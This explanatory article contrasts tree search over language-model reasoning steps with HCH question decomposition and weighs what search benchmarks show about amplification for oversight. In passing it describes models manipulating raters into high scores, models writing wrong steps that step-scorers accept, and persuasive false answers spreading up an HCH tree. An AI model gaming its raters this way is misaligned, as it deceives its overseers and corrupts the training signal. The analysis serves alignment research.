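# Tree search over reasoning steps and HCH-style question decomposition: how they differ, and what search results show about amplification

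## Two tree-shaped ways of using a language model

Tree search and question decomposition are two ways to get a better answer from a language model by running it many times instead of once. In tree search, a program has the model propose several next steps towards an answer, scores them, and continues from the most promising. In question decomposition, a person or a model breaks the question into smaller ones, has a separate copy of the model answer each, and builds the final answer from the replies. HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), a thought experiment from AI alignment research, is an idealised form of question decomposition. In it, a person answers questions with access to a machine that imitates that same person, including their access to the machine.

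Diagrams of tree search and HCH both show a tree with a model call at every node. Writers use "decompose" for both methods, and some also use "amplification" for both. The similarity is mostly in the diagrams and vocabulary, and it becomes a problem when someone takes a good result for tree search as evidence that HCH would work.

### Calls, prompts and chains of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the basic cycle that Sharon (2026) describes in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The text that starts the cycle is the prompt. One run of the model on one prompt is a language-model call, and it can draw only on the prompt and what the model learned in training.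 If a second call needs the result of a first, a person or a program has to copy that result into the second prompt. Chat products hide this copying from the user. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the provider's software adds every prompt and reply to a running text, called the context, and sends the model that text at each new turn.

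A language model's context has a maximum length. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) described this limit as part of a fundamental defect in the language models of the time. Context lengths have grown a great deal since, and *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites models that process millions of tokens. But it also reports that models tend to neglect passages in the middle of a long context, so a designer still has to decide what goes into each prompt. Tree search and HCH differ sharply in what they include.

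A model can answer at once or write out intermediate steps first. In one question that Mialon and colleagues reproduce, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With a few worked examples in the prompt, a model tends to write that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 before it gives the answer. These written steps are called a chain of thought, and they greatly improved the results of early models. In figures that Mialon and colleagues collected, Google's PaLM scored 17% without a chain of thought and 54% with one on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to produce models that routinely write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues discuss.

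In a single chain, each step becomes part of the text from which the next one follows, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Newer models do sometimes stop and reconsider mid-chain. Another remedy is to use a program that calls the model many times. The simplest such program, self-consistency, samples several chains from one prompt and returns the most common final answer. More elaborate programs record partial results and choose what to ask next. Sharon describes these systems as a search program that manages the tree and calls the model as a "stateless component" at particular moments. The tree therefore exists in the program's records, and the model receives only the current prompt. The meaning of a tree of calls depends on what the program puts into each prompt and what it does with each reply.

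### The problem that HCH addresses

To train a model, developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that training signal comes from. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can look at a proposed economic policy, or a security plan for a large computer network, and reliably tell whether it is good. They call such tasks "beyond human scale". Waiting years to see how a policy turns out is too slow. Developers could train on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users report being, but a model that optimises that measure hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues propose building the missing signal out of smaller judgements. A person splits the hard question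 into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the replies. The model then trains on the result. HCH describes what this process would become if it could continue without limit. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses HCH as a bound on what a human overseer could accomplish by delegating to copies of themselves.

The problem is still open in 2026. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that common training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, depend on people judging a model's outputs accurately, but it doesn't settle which tasks people can usefully break up. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), most existing proposals for supervising hard tasks rely on decomposition, and some of the pieces will also need human judgement. Decomposition then helps only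 if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Because there is no track record to show whether decomposition works for oversight, it is tempting to rely on results from tree search instead.

### Alternatives in one tree, subquestions in the other

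*Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) uses tree search to solve small Sudoku puzzles. The root of the tree is the unsolved board, and each branch is a different way to fill in a few more cells. The prompts follow one template, which gives the problem and the partial solution so far and asks for the next step. A checker rejects boards that break the rules. When a board is invalid, or hasn't led to a solution after several attempts, the program goes back up the tree and tries something else. The branches are alternatives, so the search ends as soon as one of them reaches a complete, valid board.

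The other tree breaks a question into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the largest risks would be in carrying out a hundred-page design document. That question is the root. Its branches are new questions, which might include which components depend on a single supplier, or what happens to stored data if the power fails. A separate copy of the model answers each one, given only that question and the relevant part of the document, and may break its question up again. The hope is that the questions eventually become small enough to depend on only a few isolated facts. Each copy that asked questions then combines the answers, up to the root. An answer about suppliers cannot replace one about power failures, so if a branch comes back empty or wrong, the final answer lacks something it needs.

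### What "decompose" means in each case

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) gave tree search over reasoning steps its usual name. The first of the method's four design decisions, headed "Thought decomposition", is "How to decompose the intermediate process into thought steps". This means choosing how long each step should be on the path from the problem to one answer, not dividing the problem into subproblems. A step is a couple of words in a crossword, one line of equation in an arithmetic puzzle, and a paragraph-long plan in a writing task. Steps should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for it to assess whether a candidate helps. The question itself stays whole, because every node of the tree contains the original input together with the steps so far. Similarly, the first element of every state in Sharon's formal version is the full problem prompt.

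The survey by Chen and colleagues comes closer to blurring the two methods. They write that tree search lets language models "decompose intricate problems into manageable components", which taken alone could also describe HCH. But the passage as a whole describes alternatives. In the sentence before, they explain that the branches stand for "different potential solution paths", and in the sentence after, they mention considering several hypotheses at once. So "components" most naturally means steps.

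A few paragraphs later, Chen and colleagues make a claim that is harder to defend, that Tree of Thoughts uses a tree "to decompose a problem into subproblems and solve them using separate LLM prompts". Besta and colleagues had used nearly the same clause a year earlier about Long's design. Long instead describes trial and error with backtracking, and his prompts restate the puzzle each time. Every call in his system receives the same question about the same Sudoku. The later wording is still partly defensible, because filling in a few cells is a smaller job than solving a board, and each small job has its own prompt.

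Besta and colleagues do recognise that branching usually aims either at task decomposition or at sampling, which means making more attempts in the hope that one is good. But they don't keep these purposes separate when they discuss how many branches to use. They suggest that complicated problems benefit from decomposition into many diverse subproblems, partly because the diversity helps self-consistency. Self-consistency takes a vote among answers, which makes sense only if they answer the same question. In a word problem from Mialon and colleagues, Amy needs 4 minutes to climb a water slide and 1 minute to come down, and the slide closes in 15 minutes. One subproblem is how long each trip takes (5 minutes), and the other is how many times she can slide before closing (3). A vote between 5 and 3 would be meaningless. Besta and colleagues may have meant several different ways of dividing up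 one problem, each ending in a full answer that could be voted on, but their wording doesn't make this clear.

Diagrams don't distinguish the two uses either. In Besta and colleagues' notation, a node is any step in solving a task and an edge is any dependency between steps. When a writer revises a paragraph, an edge runs from the old version to the new one. When a program splits a list of numbers to sort the parts separately, edges run from the full list to each part. The notation uses the same kind of edge for both, although the new paragraph replaces the old one and each short list is only part of the long one. Mialon and colleagues used the terms even more loosely in earlier work, defining reasoning itself as decomposing a complex task into simpler subtasks. By that definition, even a plain chain of thought is decomposition.

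*Reasoning Topology Matters* (2026) offers more precise terms in a table that lists trees under "search reasoning" and networks under "dependency reasoning". These terms help little with HCH, which people draw as a tree even though each answer in it depends on the answers below.

None of these papers is about HCH, and sometimes using "subproblem" to mean "next step" does little harm when the aim is to compare how well prompting methods solve puzzles. But the loose usage can mislead a reader who is interested in oversight. In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 4% of cases of an arithmetic puzzle with a chain of thought and 74% with tree search. Someone who has read that the method solves subproblems with separate prompts could conclude from those figures that dividing hard questions among copies of a model works, and HCH needs something very like that to be true.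 This raises two questions. How do the methods differ, apart from the shape of their diagrams? And when tree search gives a better answer than a single call, what does that show about the kind of amplification HCH requires?

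## Searching over reasoning steps: Tree of Thoughts and Monte Carlo tree search

A program that searches over reasoning steps has to store partial solutions, extend them, score them and recognise a finished one. Sharon defines these jobs in the vocabulary of classical search, the older field of AI that built programs for route-finding and puzzles. One reasoning step is a "thought". A state is a list, s = [z0, z1, …, zt], in which z0 is the text of the problem and z1 to zt are the thoughts so far. The search begins at [z0]. A successor function takes a state and returns several new ones, each with one more thought at the end. An evaluator scores how promising a state looks, and a goal test checks whether the state is a valid solution. A search strategy sets the order in which the program extends states.

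Earlier descriptions often merged the evaluator with the goal test. Sharon separates them, and the two can differ greatly in reliability. In an arithmetic puzzle, for example, a calculator can run the goal test, but the program may have to rely on the model's guess about whether a partial attempt will succeed.

The successor function also differs from the one in chess, where a program can list every legal move. A thought is a stretch of text, so the number of possible thoughts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible thoughts of ten tokens. The program therefore samples only a few from the model, either by running the same prompt several times or by prompting once for a list. If it extends the same state twice, it will probably get different thoughts. However good the evaluator is, a search can fail because the model never generated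 the right step.

Sharon specifies that every prompt must contain the complete list from z0 to zt, whether it is used to get a next step, a score or a verdict on a finished solution. Each call therefore includes the whole problem and the steps on its own path, but nothing from other branches.

An example from Sharon's appendix shows how the parts work together. Block A sits on B, which sits on C, and the goal is to have C on B. The first two moves put A on the table and B on A. The program samples three candidates for the third move: put A on C, put C on B, or put B on the table. A validator rejects the first because B is on top of A. For each of the others, the program adds the number of moves so far, including the candidate (g), to the model's estimate of the moves remaining (h). Putting C on B scores 3 + 0 = 3, and putting B on the table scores 3 + 1 = 4. The program tries putting C on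 B first because its total is lower, and a simulator confirms that this move reaches the goal. The three candidates were alternatives for the same move, so the finished plan needed only one of them.

### Tree of Thoughts on the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Tree of Thoughts* uses the input 4 9 10 13 as its example. One solution takes three equations, each of which is one thought: 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

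The program starts by giving GPT-4 the four numbers and asking for possible next steps. One useful reply is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Suppose GPT-4 also proposes 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and 9 × 10 = 90, which leaves 4, 13 and 90. In separate calls, the program asks GPT-4 to label each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether it can still reach 24. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to try a few quick calculations and use common sense about the size of the numbers.

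For 4, 4 and 10, it is easy to find (10 − 4) × 4 = 24, so "sure" is the right label. The set with 90 in it looks too big, and "impossible" is correct. The set 10, 13 and 13 is harder to judge. It can't make 24, but its numbers are about the right size, so GPT-4 could easily answer "maybe". The program samples the label several times for each candidate and turns the labels into numbers (Sharon gives 2, 1 and 0 as an example). It then keeps the b highest-scoring candidates, where b is the breadth of the search, and discards the rest.

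In the second round, the program extends every state it kept. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10. These states are easier to label because two numbers allow very few combinations. 4 and 6 can make 24, but 8 and 10 can't. If the program kept 10, 13 and 13 in the first round because of a mistaken "maybe", the model should now label its successors "impossible", and the program should drop them. The third round produces 4 × 6 = 24, and the equations on that path combine into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

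In this puzzle, the proposal prompt contains only the remaining numbers, not the earlier equations. Leaving the equations out does no harm, because a player needs only the remaining numbers and the target to finish the game. Each call therefore still covers the whole remaining problem.

The search is breadth-first, so the program finishes one round for all surviving states before it starts the next. With a breadth of 5, it makes at most 11 proposal calls (one in the first round and five in each of the others), plus the calls for labels. A mistaken "impossible" can do more damage than a mistaken "maybe", which wastes some of these calls, because, as Sharon points out, the search never returns to a state that falls outside the best b. Sometimes the program can still recover by taking the same steps in a different order. If it wrongly discards 13 − 9 = 4 as a first step, it can start with 10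 − 4 = 6, follow it with 13 − 9 = 4, and arrive at the same pair of numbers.

### What GPT-4 gained from search in 2023

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard games. It solved 4% with a chain of thought, 9.0% with self-consistency over 100 chains, and 74% with tree search at a breadth of 5. With a breadth of 1, tree search solved 45%.

Tree of Thoughts also reports that at least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49% of games. So GPT-4 could produce a correct solution to about half of the games, given enough attempts, but correct chains were too rare to win a vote. In this puzzle, a calculator can pick out a correct chain by checking whether its expression equals 24. The fairest measure of what the tree adds is therefore the difference between 49% and 74%, which is much smaller than the widely quoted jump from 4% to 74%. The two methods generated similar amounts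 of text, about 5,500 tokens per game for the tree and 6,700 for the 100 chains, although the tree cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

The remaining advantage probably comes from catching mistakes early. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, because the numbers left over could no longer make 24. A tree search can drop such a chain after one step, instead of completing it as a program that samples whole chains would.

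Search helped much less where GPT-4 was already doing well. On 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a simple version of the method scored 90%, against 86% for a chain of thought. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge, it scored 83% against 82%. Yao and colleagues attribute the StrategyQA result to missing knowledge, which searching the model's own ideas further won't supply.

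Tree of Thoughts used depth-first search for five-by-five crosswords. The program fills in the most promising word, continues from there, and backtracks a step when the evaluator rates a remaining clue as impossible. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles and got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought. Removing backtracking lowered the share of correct words from 60% to 20%. Removing only pruning, so that the program kept exploring branches the evaluator had rejected, lowered it to 41.5%.

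The crossword evaluator also made serious mistakes, such as treating the correct answer "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda". The version without pruning found correct solutions to three puzzles that the full method could not solve within its limit of 100 steps, but it output a correct solution to only one puzzle because the program's rule for choosing a final board was poor. When an oracle chose the best board from the full method's search, the number of solved puzzles rose from 4 to 7. On balance, pruning still saved more steps than it wasted.

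The creative-writing task has no answer key. The model receives four random sentences and must write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. The program generates several plans, has GPT-4 vote for the best, generates several passages from that plan, and has GPT-4 vote again. GPT-4 rated the results 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for passages written with a chain of thought. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree-search passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, and found the other 38 pairs about equal.

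This looks like a real improvement, but it may not have required branching. GPT-4 scored 7.67 when it wrote a passage directly and then revised it repeatedly, slightly higher than tree search without revision. Revision suits a task like this because the model can criticise the passage as a whole. Sharon warns that revision works badly when the first draft is fundamentally wrong, since small repairs rarely lead to a completely different solution.

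### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts depends on judging partial solutions. Monte Carlo tree search, first developed for game playing, can avoid this by completing them and checking the results. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, recommend it for reasoning tasks in which scores are noisy, rare or available only at the end. The program repeats a cycle of four steps and records how often it has visited each node and how much reward followed.

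The first step is selection. Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, and at each node it picks the child with the highest UCT score. UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", a rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006:

UCT = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here w is the total reward from visits to the child, n is the number of those visits, N is the number of visits to the child's parent, and c is a constant the designer chooses. The first term is the child's average reward. The second term is larger for children the program has visited less, so a larger c makes the program explore more. An unvisited child gets an infinite score, so the program tries every child once before comparing them.

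When selection reaches the edge of the tree, expansion begins. The model proposes a next thought, and the program adds it as a new node. During evaluation, the model continues from the new thought to a complete answer, called a rollout, and a checker scores it. Some systems instead use a trained model to estimate the new node's value. In the last step, backup, the program adds the result to every node on the path back to the root.

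Suppose that a geometry problem has two possible first steps, setting up coordinates or drawing an extra line, and that the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. After ten rounds, the program has tried coordinates 7 times with 4 successes, and the extra line 3 times with 1 success. With c = 1, the scores are:

- **Coordinates:** 4/7 + √(ln 10 / 7) = 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14
- **Extra line:** 1/3 + √(ln 10 / 3) = 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21

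The program selects the extra line, even though its average is lower, because three attempts are weak evidence against it. The model proposes a new thought along that path and completes the solution, and the checker finds the answer correct. Backup raises the extra line's record to 2 successes in 4 visits and the root's to 6 in 11. The new scores are 1.16 for coordinates and 1.27 for the extra line, so the program selects the extra line again in the next round. If the answer had been wrong, the extra line's score would have dropped to 1.02, and the program would have returned to coordinates. Unlike a breadth-first search that permanently discards states, this search can return to a neglected branch.

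Repeated sampling also suits language models because, as Sharon notes, they can propose different thoughts each time the program extends the same state. One bad proposal is therefore only weak evidence that the state it came from is bad.

Many language-model systems change the basic algorithm. Some that Wei and colleagues survey adjust the selection rule to favour thoughts to which the model assigns high probability. Systems also differ in how they back up values. Averaging over rollouts is steadier in mathematics, while code generators often keep the maximum because one program that passes the tests is enough. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics. Other systems make every node a complete answer and every branch a rewrite of it. In all these versions, the nodes are still alternative attempts at the same question.

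### How much search depends on its evaluator

Extra attempts only help if the program can recognise a good one. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The chance that an attempt is correct and accepted is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it is wrong and accepted is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The evaluator therefore accepts 41% of attempts, and an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.27/0.41, or about 66%.

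This is a large improvement on 30%, but further attempts don't add to it. With ten independent attempts, the program is almost certain (99.5%) to have at least one accepted answer, but that answer is still correct only 66% of the time. A better evaluator that accepted only 5% of wrong answers would raise this to 89%. On a harder question, where the model was right in only 5% of its attempts, an answer accepted by the original evaluator would have a 19% chance of being correct.

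The calculation assumes that the program returns one accepted answer without comparing it to the others. A vote among several accepted answers could do better, provided that the evaluator's mistakes are independent and don't all lead to the same wrong answer. More attempts can also reduce accuracy if the evaluator gives graded scores and the program picks the highest, because a wider search has more chances to find an answer that scores well for reasons other than being correct. Wei and colleagues report this effect in systems with weak evaluators, where accuracy falls as search increases.

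In tree search, the evaluator also decides which paths to prune along the way. If only one path leads to a solution and the evaluator wrongly prunes it 10% of the time at each of three steps, the search loses the solution in 27% of cases. But in the Game of 24, proposing good steps seems to matter more than evaluating them. Tree search with the weaker model GPT-3.5 in both roles solved only 19% of games. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose steps and GPT-3.5 evaluate them, the method solved 64%. With the roles reversed, it solved 31%. They concluded that generating steps was the bottleneck. However, steps in this puzzle are easy to evaluate, because the evaluator only has to judge two or three small numbers.

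In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested the role of the evaluator, which they call a discriminator, on harder tasks. CodeLlama-13B wrote either database queries or short Python programs to solve mathematics problems. They compared tree search with re-ranking, a much simpler method that samples a few complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Their version of Monte Carlo tree search always extends the highest-scoring partial program, without UCT's bonus for neglected branches.

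To control the evaluator's quality, they first built an artificial one that looked up the right answer. It gave a true score with a probability they could set, and an inverted score otherwise. When that probability was 80% or lower, tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking. Its results rose sharply at 90%, where it began to beat re-ranking. They next used real language models as evaluators. The table gives the percentage of correct queries on Spider, one of their two database benchmarks, where CodeLlama-13B scored 62.3% with a single answer and no search.

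| Evaluator | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge queries | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| The same evaluator, with the results of running each query | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| Perfect evaluator | 71.0 | 76.2 |

With the unaided evaluator, both methods did worse than no search. Running the queries helped a lot, partly because the program could throw out any that failed to run. Tree search beat re-ranking only when the evaluator was perfect. Given one correct and one incorrect query, the evaluator in the middle row picked the correct one 88.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 with the same help reached 90.0%, and tree search still scored a point below re-ranking. This suggests that 90% may be too low a threshold for real evaluators. The artificial evaluator made its mistakes at random, while a real model may repeatedly miss the same kind of error.

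The team also examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the evaluator had scored a wrong query above a correct one. In the other 11, the search had stopped before it found a correct query. When a bad partial query received a high score, the search tended to pursue it without exploring alternatives. Tree search was also much slower than re-ranking. On Bird, the other database benchmark, it took 296 seconds per question with an unaided CodeLlama-13B evaluator, while re-ranking took 17.

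These models are now several generations old, so the study is weak evidence of how well current models judge answers. GPT-4-Turbo already ranked the correct program first in 93.8% of pairs on GSM8K, but it was too expensive to include in the full comparison. The relationship between evaluator and search should hold longer than the particular scores. Tree search results always depend on the model's proposals, the evaluator and the search strategy together, and a perfect or nearly perfect evaluator can account for much of the gain.

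### Search and reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models do much of their exploring within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek trained one such model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on problems whose answers a program could check. It rewarded correct final answers without prescribing how the model should reason. The model learned to check its work, abandon approaches and try others. It solved 61.8% of problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

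A long chain can include the same trial and error as a tree search, but failed attempts stay in the text, so later steps can draw on what went wrong. A state in Tree of Thoughts contains only its own path, so the model can't learn from a failure on another branch unless the program copies it into the prompt. But the program can enforce a fresh start, while a model in a long chain may keep following a bad idea. The DeepSeek report says R1's chains sometimes get trapped in this way.

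DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two programs that learned to play board games. It reports the attempt under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts". The team prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps and used a value model, a trained evaluator of partial solutions, to guide a search for answers. It then trained both models on the resulting questions and answers and repeated the process, hoping that better models would find better answers, which would in turn produce better models.

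Two problems stopped this from working at scale. Text offers vastly more possible continuations than chess does, so the team limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The search also depended on the value model at every step, and it was hard to train that model to judge partial reasoning reliably. DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score individual steps during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this happens because a model can learn to write incorrect steps that the scorer rates as correct.

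The report concludes that search can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but that using search to improve the models over repeated rounds of training remains unsolved. It also warns readers not to infer that the approach can't produce effective reasoning models. People sometimes cite this episode as evidence that tree search doesn't work for language models, which is a broader claim than the report makes.

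The report does suggest that a separate selection step has less left to gain on some tests. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, R1 answered 79.8% of questions correctly in one attempt, and voting among several attempts raised this to 86.7%. At least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90.0% of questions, so even a perfect evaluator choosing among them would have gained only about three points over the vote. In the Game of 24 two years earlier, the corresponding gap was 40 points. An explicit search could still find solutions that none of the 64 attempts contained, and DeepSeek names Monte Carlo tree search as a possible complement to long chains.

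Other researchers have since used tree search during training to find good examples for the model to learn from. In *DeepSearch* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for that size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. The developers take this as a sign that broader exploration can improve a model more than longer training. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) describes several similar projects and identifies deciding where to branch as a central difficulty. Some programs branch at random or after a fixed length of text, and others branch where the model is most uncertain. According to the paper, none of these rules produces enough variety. A model trained successfully with search can answer questions without a visible tree.

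The August 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, the broadest recent review of explicit search, covers mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer or run tests. In these areas, studies of Monte Carlo tree search routinely report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes a single answer by always taking the most likely next token. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, as the Game of 24 results show. A fairer baseline would use the same amount of computation on independent attempts. Wei and colleagues say that papers are difficult to compare because they measure computation differently, and propose separately reporting the computation used to generate, evaluate and verify answers. None of the results above compares tree search with a 2026 reasoning model that spends the same number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning.

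The survey also lists cases where search is a poor choice. Search helps little on easy questions, and it can do harm when the evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness. When checking takes a lot of compute, the program can't explore very far. For open-ended writing with no verifiable answer, search usually improves only marginally on a strong baseline. The economic policies and security plans that motivate HCH are closer to open-ended writing than to the Game of 24, because nobody has a reliable test for a finished policy or plan.

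## HCH: giving the parts of a question to separate copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. When Hugh types in a question, a copy of Hugh works on it, and that copy can put its own questions to further copies. Christiano thought this was the best precise way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", although he said it had plenty of problems.

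The original definition sets no limit on Hugh's time, the number of questions he asks or the number of levels below him. The process is easier to follow with limits. Suppose that each copy has a thinking time t and can ask at most k questions, and that there are d levels, counting Hugh himself as the first. Then:

- **HCH(1, Q)** is the answer that Hugh writes to question Q in time t, without a machine.
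- **HCH(d, Q)**, for d greater than 1, is the answer that Hugh writes to Q in time t when he can put up to k questions to a machine that answers each question q with HCH(d − 1, q).

Hugh's clock stops while he waits for a reply, so the copies' work doesn't use up his time. If each person asks up to k questions and there are d levels, the process involves up to 1 + k + k² + … + k^(d−1) people. The maximum is 13 people with three questions each and three levels, and 1,111,111,111 with ten questions each and ten levels.

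### Where the recursion stops

Richard Kennaway noted in a comment on Christiano's text that, without a depth limit, it isn't obvious that anyone ever answers a question. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy, because the copies imitate him perfectly, and no question gets answered.

Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can adopt a better policy of answering any question he can manage himself and splitting only those that are too complicated. The base case then comes from Hugh's own behaviour. Kennaway restated this as a condition that Hugh may only ask questions "smaller" than the one he received, in an ordering that doesn't allow an endless chain of ever smaller questions. The smallest questions then have definite answers, which determine the answers to the next smallest, and so on up to the original.

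If Hugh breaks this condition, more than one machine may fit the definition. Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a painting is a forgery, and he asks the machine the same question and repeats its answer. If the machine answers "yes", Hugh says "yes", so the machine has imitated him correctly. The same is true if it answers "no", so the definition doesn't determine which answer the machine should give.

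The commenter cousin_it gave a more worrying case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. A machine that gave this answer to every question Hugh asked it would also satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that there is a class of solutions when questions keep leading to further questions without end. He thought someone would have to rule out the bad ones, and wouldn't count on a method "magically finding" the right one.

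A fixed depth removes the ambiguity if Hugh always responds the same way to the same situation. But it doesn't guarantee good answers, because a copy at the bottom could write something false but so persuasive that every copy above accepts it.

### A conjecture and its lemmas

Vaniver illustrated the better policy with a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't see how to prove it, but notices that it would follow from three lemmas, A, B and C (smaller results that serve as steps in a proof). He asks the machine about each one separately, and three fresh copies of Hugh start work. The copy working on lemma A finds that A would follow from three further lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac, and asks about those.

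An easy theorem shows what the copies pass to each other. Suppose the conjecture is that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n, and no copy has time to prove it alone.

| Copy | Question it receives | Answer it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 30? | Yes. It is divisible by 5, 3 and 2, and no two of these share a factor. |
| A | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 5? | Yes. It holds for every remainder that n can leave. |
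| Aa | Is n⁵ − n divisible by 5 if n is a multiple of 5? | Yes. Both n⁵ and n are multiples of 5. |
| Ab | Is n⁵ − n divisible by 5 if n leaves remainder 1 or 4? | Yes. Either n − 1 or n + 1 is a multiple of 5, and both are factors. |
| Ac | Is n⁵ − n divisible by 5 if n leaves remainder 2 or 3? | Yes. n² + 1 is a multiple of 5, and it is a factor. |
| B | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 3? | Yes. Its factors include three consecutive numbers, n − 1, n and n + 1. |
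| C | Is n⁵ − n always divisible by 2? | Yes. n⁵ and n are either both even or both odd. |

The copy working on Ac never learns that the original question is about divisibility by 30. It sends its proof to copy A, which has to check that the three cases cover every possible remainder. Copy A then sends Hugh, at the top, a complete proof of divisibility by 5. Hugh adds that a number divisible by 5, 3 and 2 must be divisible by 30, a step that none of the replies contained. If he had received no proof for C, he would have proved only that n⁵ − n is divisible by 15.

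A copy can also return a disproof or say that it made no progress. If the conjecture had been about 60, Hugh would have asked about divisibility by 4 instead of 2. That copy could have returned the counterexample 2⁵ − 2 = 30, which is not divisible by 4, and Hugh would have learned that the conjecture was false.

Because the copies are isolated, they repeat some work. Copies Ab, Ac and B all need to know that n⁵ − n equals n(n − 1)(n + 1)(n² + 1), and each has to work this out for itself. Vaniver expects that copies in a large tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Hugh could include the factorisation in his questions, but only if he realises in advance that it will be useful. Vaniver also suggests that copies could pass down the full chain of questions so far, to catch cases where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Each copy would then see more of the whole problem.

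### Weak and strong HCH

The lemma example uses weak HCH, in which each copy receives one question, returns one answer and has no further part in the process. In strong HCH, copies can also use pointers, which are short references to a longer document or to another copy. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studies how to split up reasoning, explains how this works. When Hugh sends a message to a copy, he gets back a reply and a pointer to the copy's new state. He can use the pointer to continue the conversation, go back to an earlier state and ask something different, or give the pointer to somebody else. Ought lists it as a problem that nobody can return a real person to the state they were in before a conversation.

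With pointers, copy Ac could write down the factorisation once and make it available to copy B. The calls would then form a network instead of a tree, and the copies could build up a shared library far larger than any one copy could read. Christiano later used "HCH" to mean the strong version, but many readers still take it to mean the weak one, so claims about what HCH could achieve may depend on which version the writer meant.

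### Versions that someone could build

Nobody can build a machine that imitates Hugh perfectly, so Christiano also defines versions that rely on imperfect tools. One version, HCHᴾ, outputs what a prediction algorithm, P, predicts a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Developers could approximate it by training P in rounds. P first learns to predict Hugh's unaided answers. Hugh then answers questions with the help of that predictor, P learns to predict his new answers, and the cycle repeats. As Rafael Harth pointed out in the comments, the full definition would take infinitely many rounds of training, so any real system can only approximate it.

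HCHᴾ differs from P's direct prediction of what the ideal HCH would say. Christiano expects the direct prediction to be more accurate in general but harder to implement. Developers have no examples of HCH's answers to train on, but they can record what a real person says when using the latest predictor.

Another version, max-HCHᴬ, outputs whatever a reinforcement learning algorithm, A, produces when it tries to maximise the rating given by a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. If asked for a proof, HCHᴾ would give one that Hugh might have written with help, whereas max-HCHᴬ could give one he would never have thought of, as long as he rated it highly after consulting max-HCHᴬ. This allows for more capable answers, but it brings back the danger that A will find answers that get high ratings by misleading the person.

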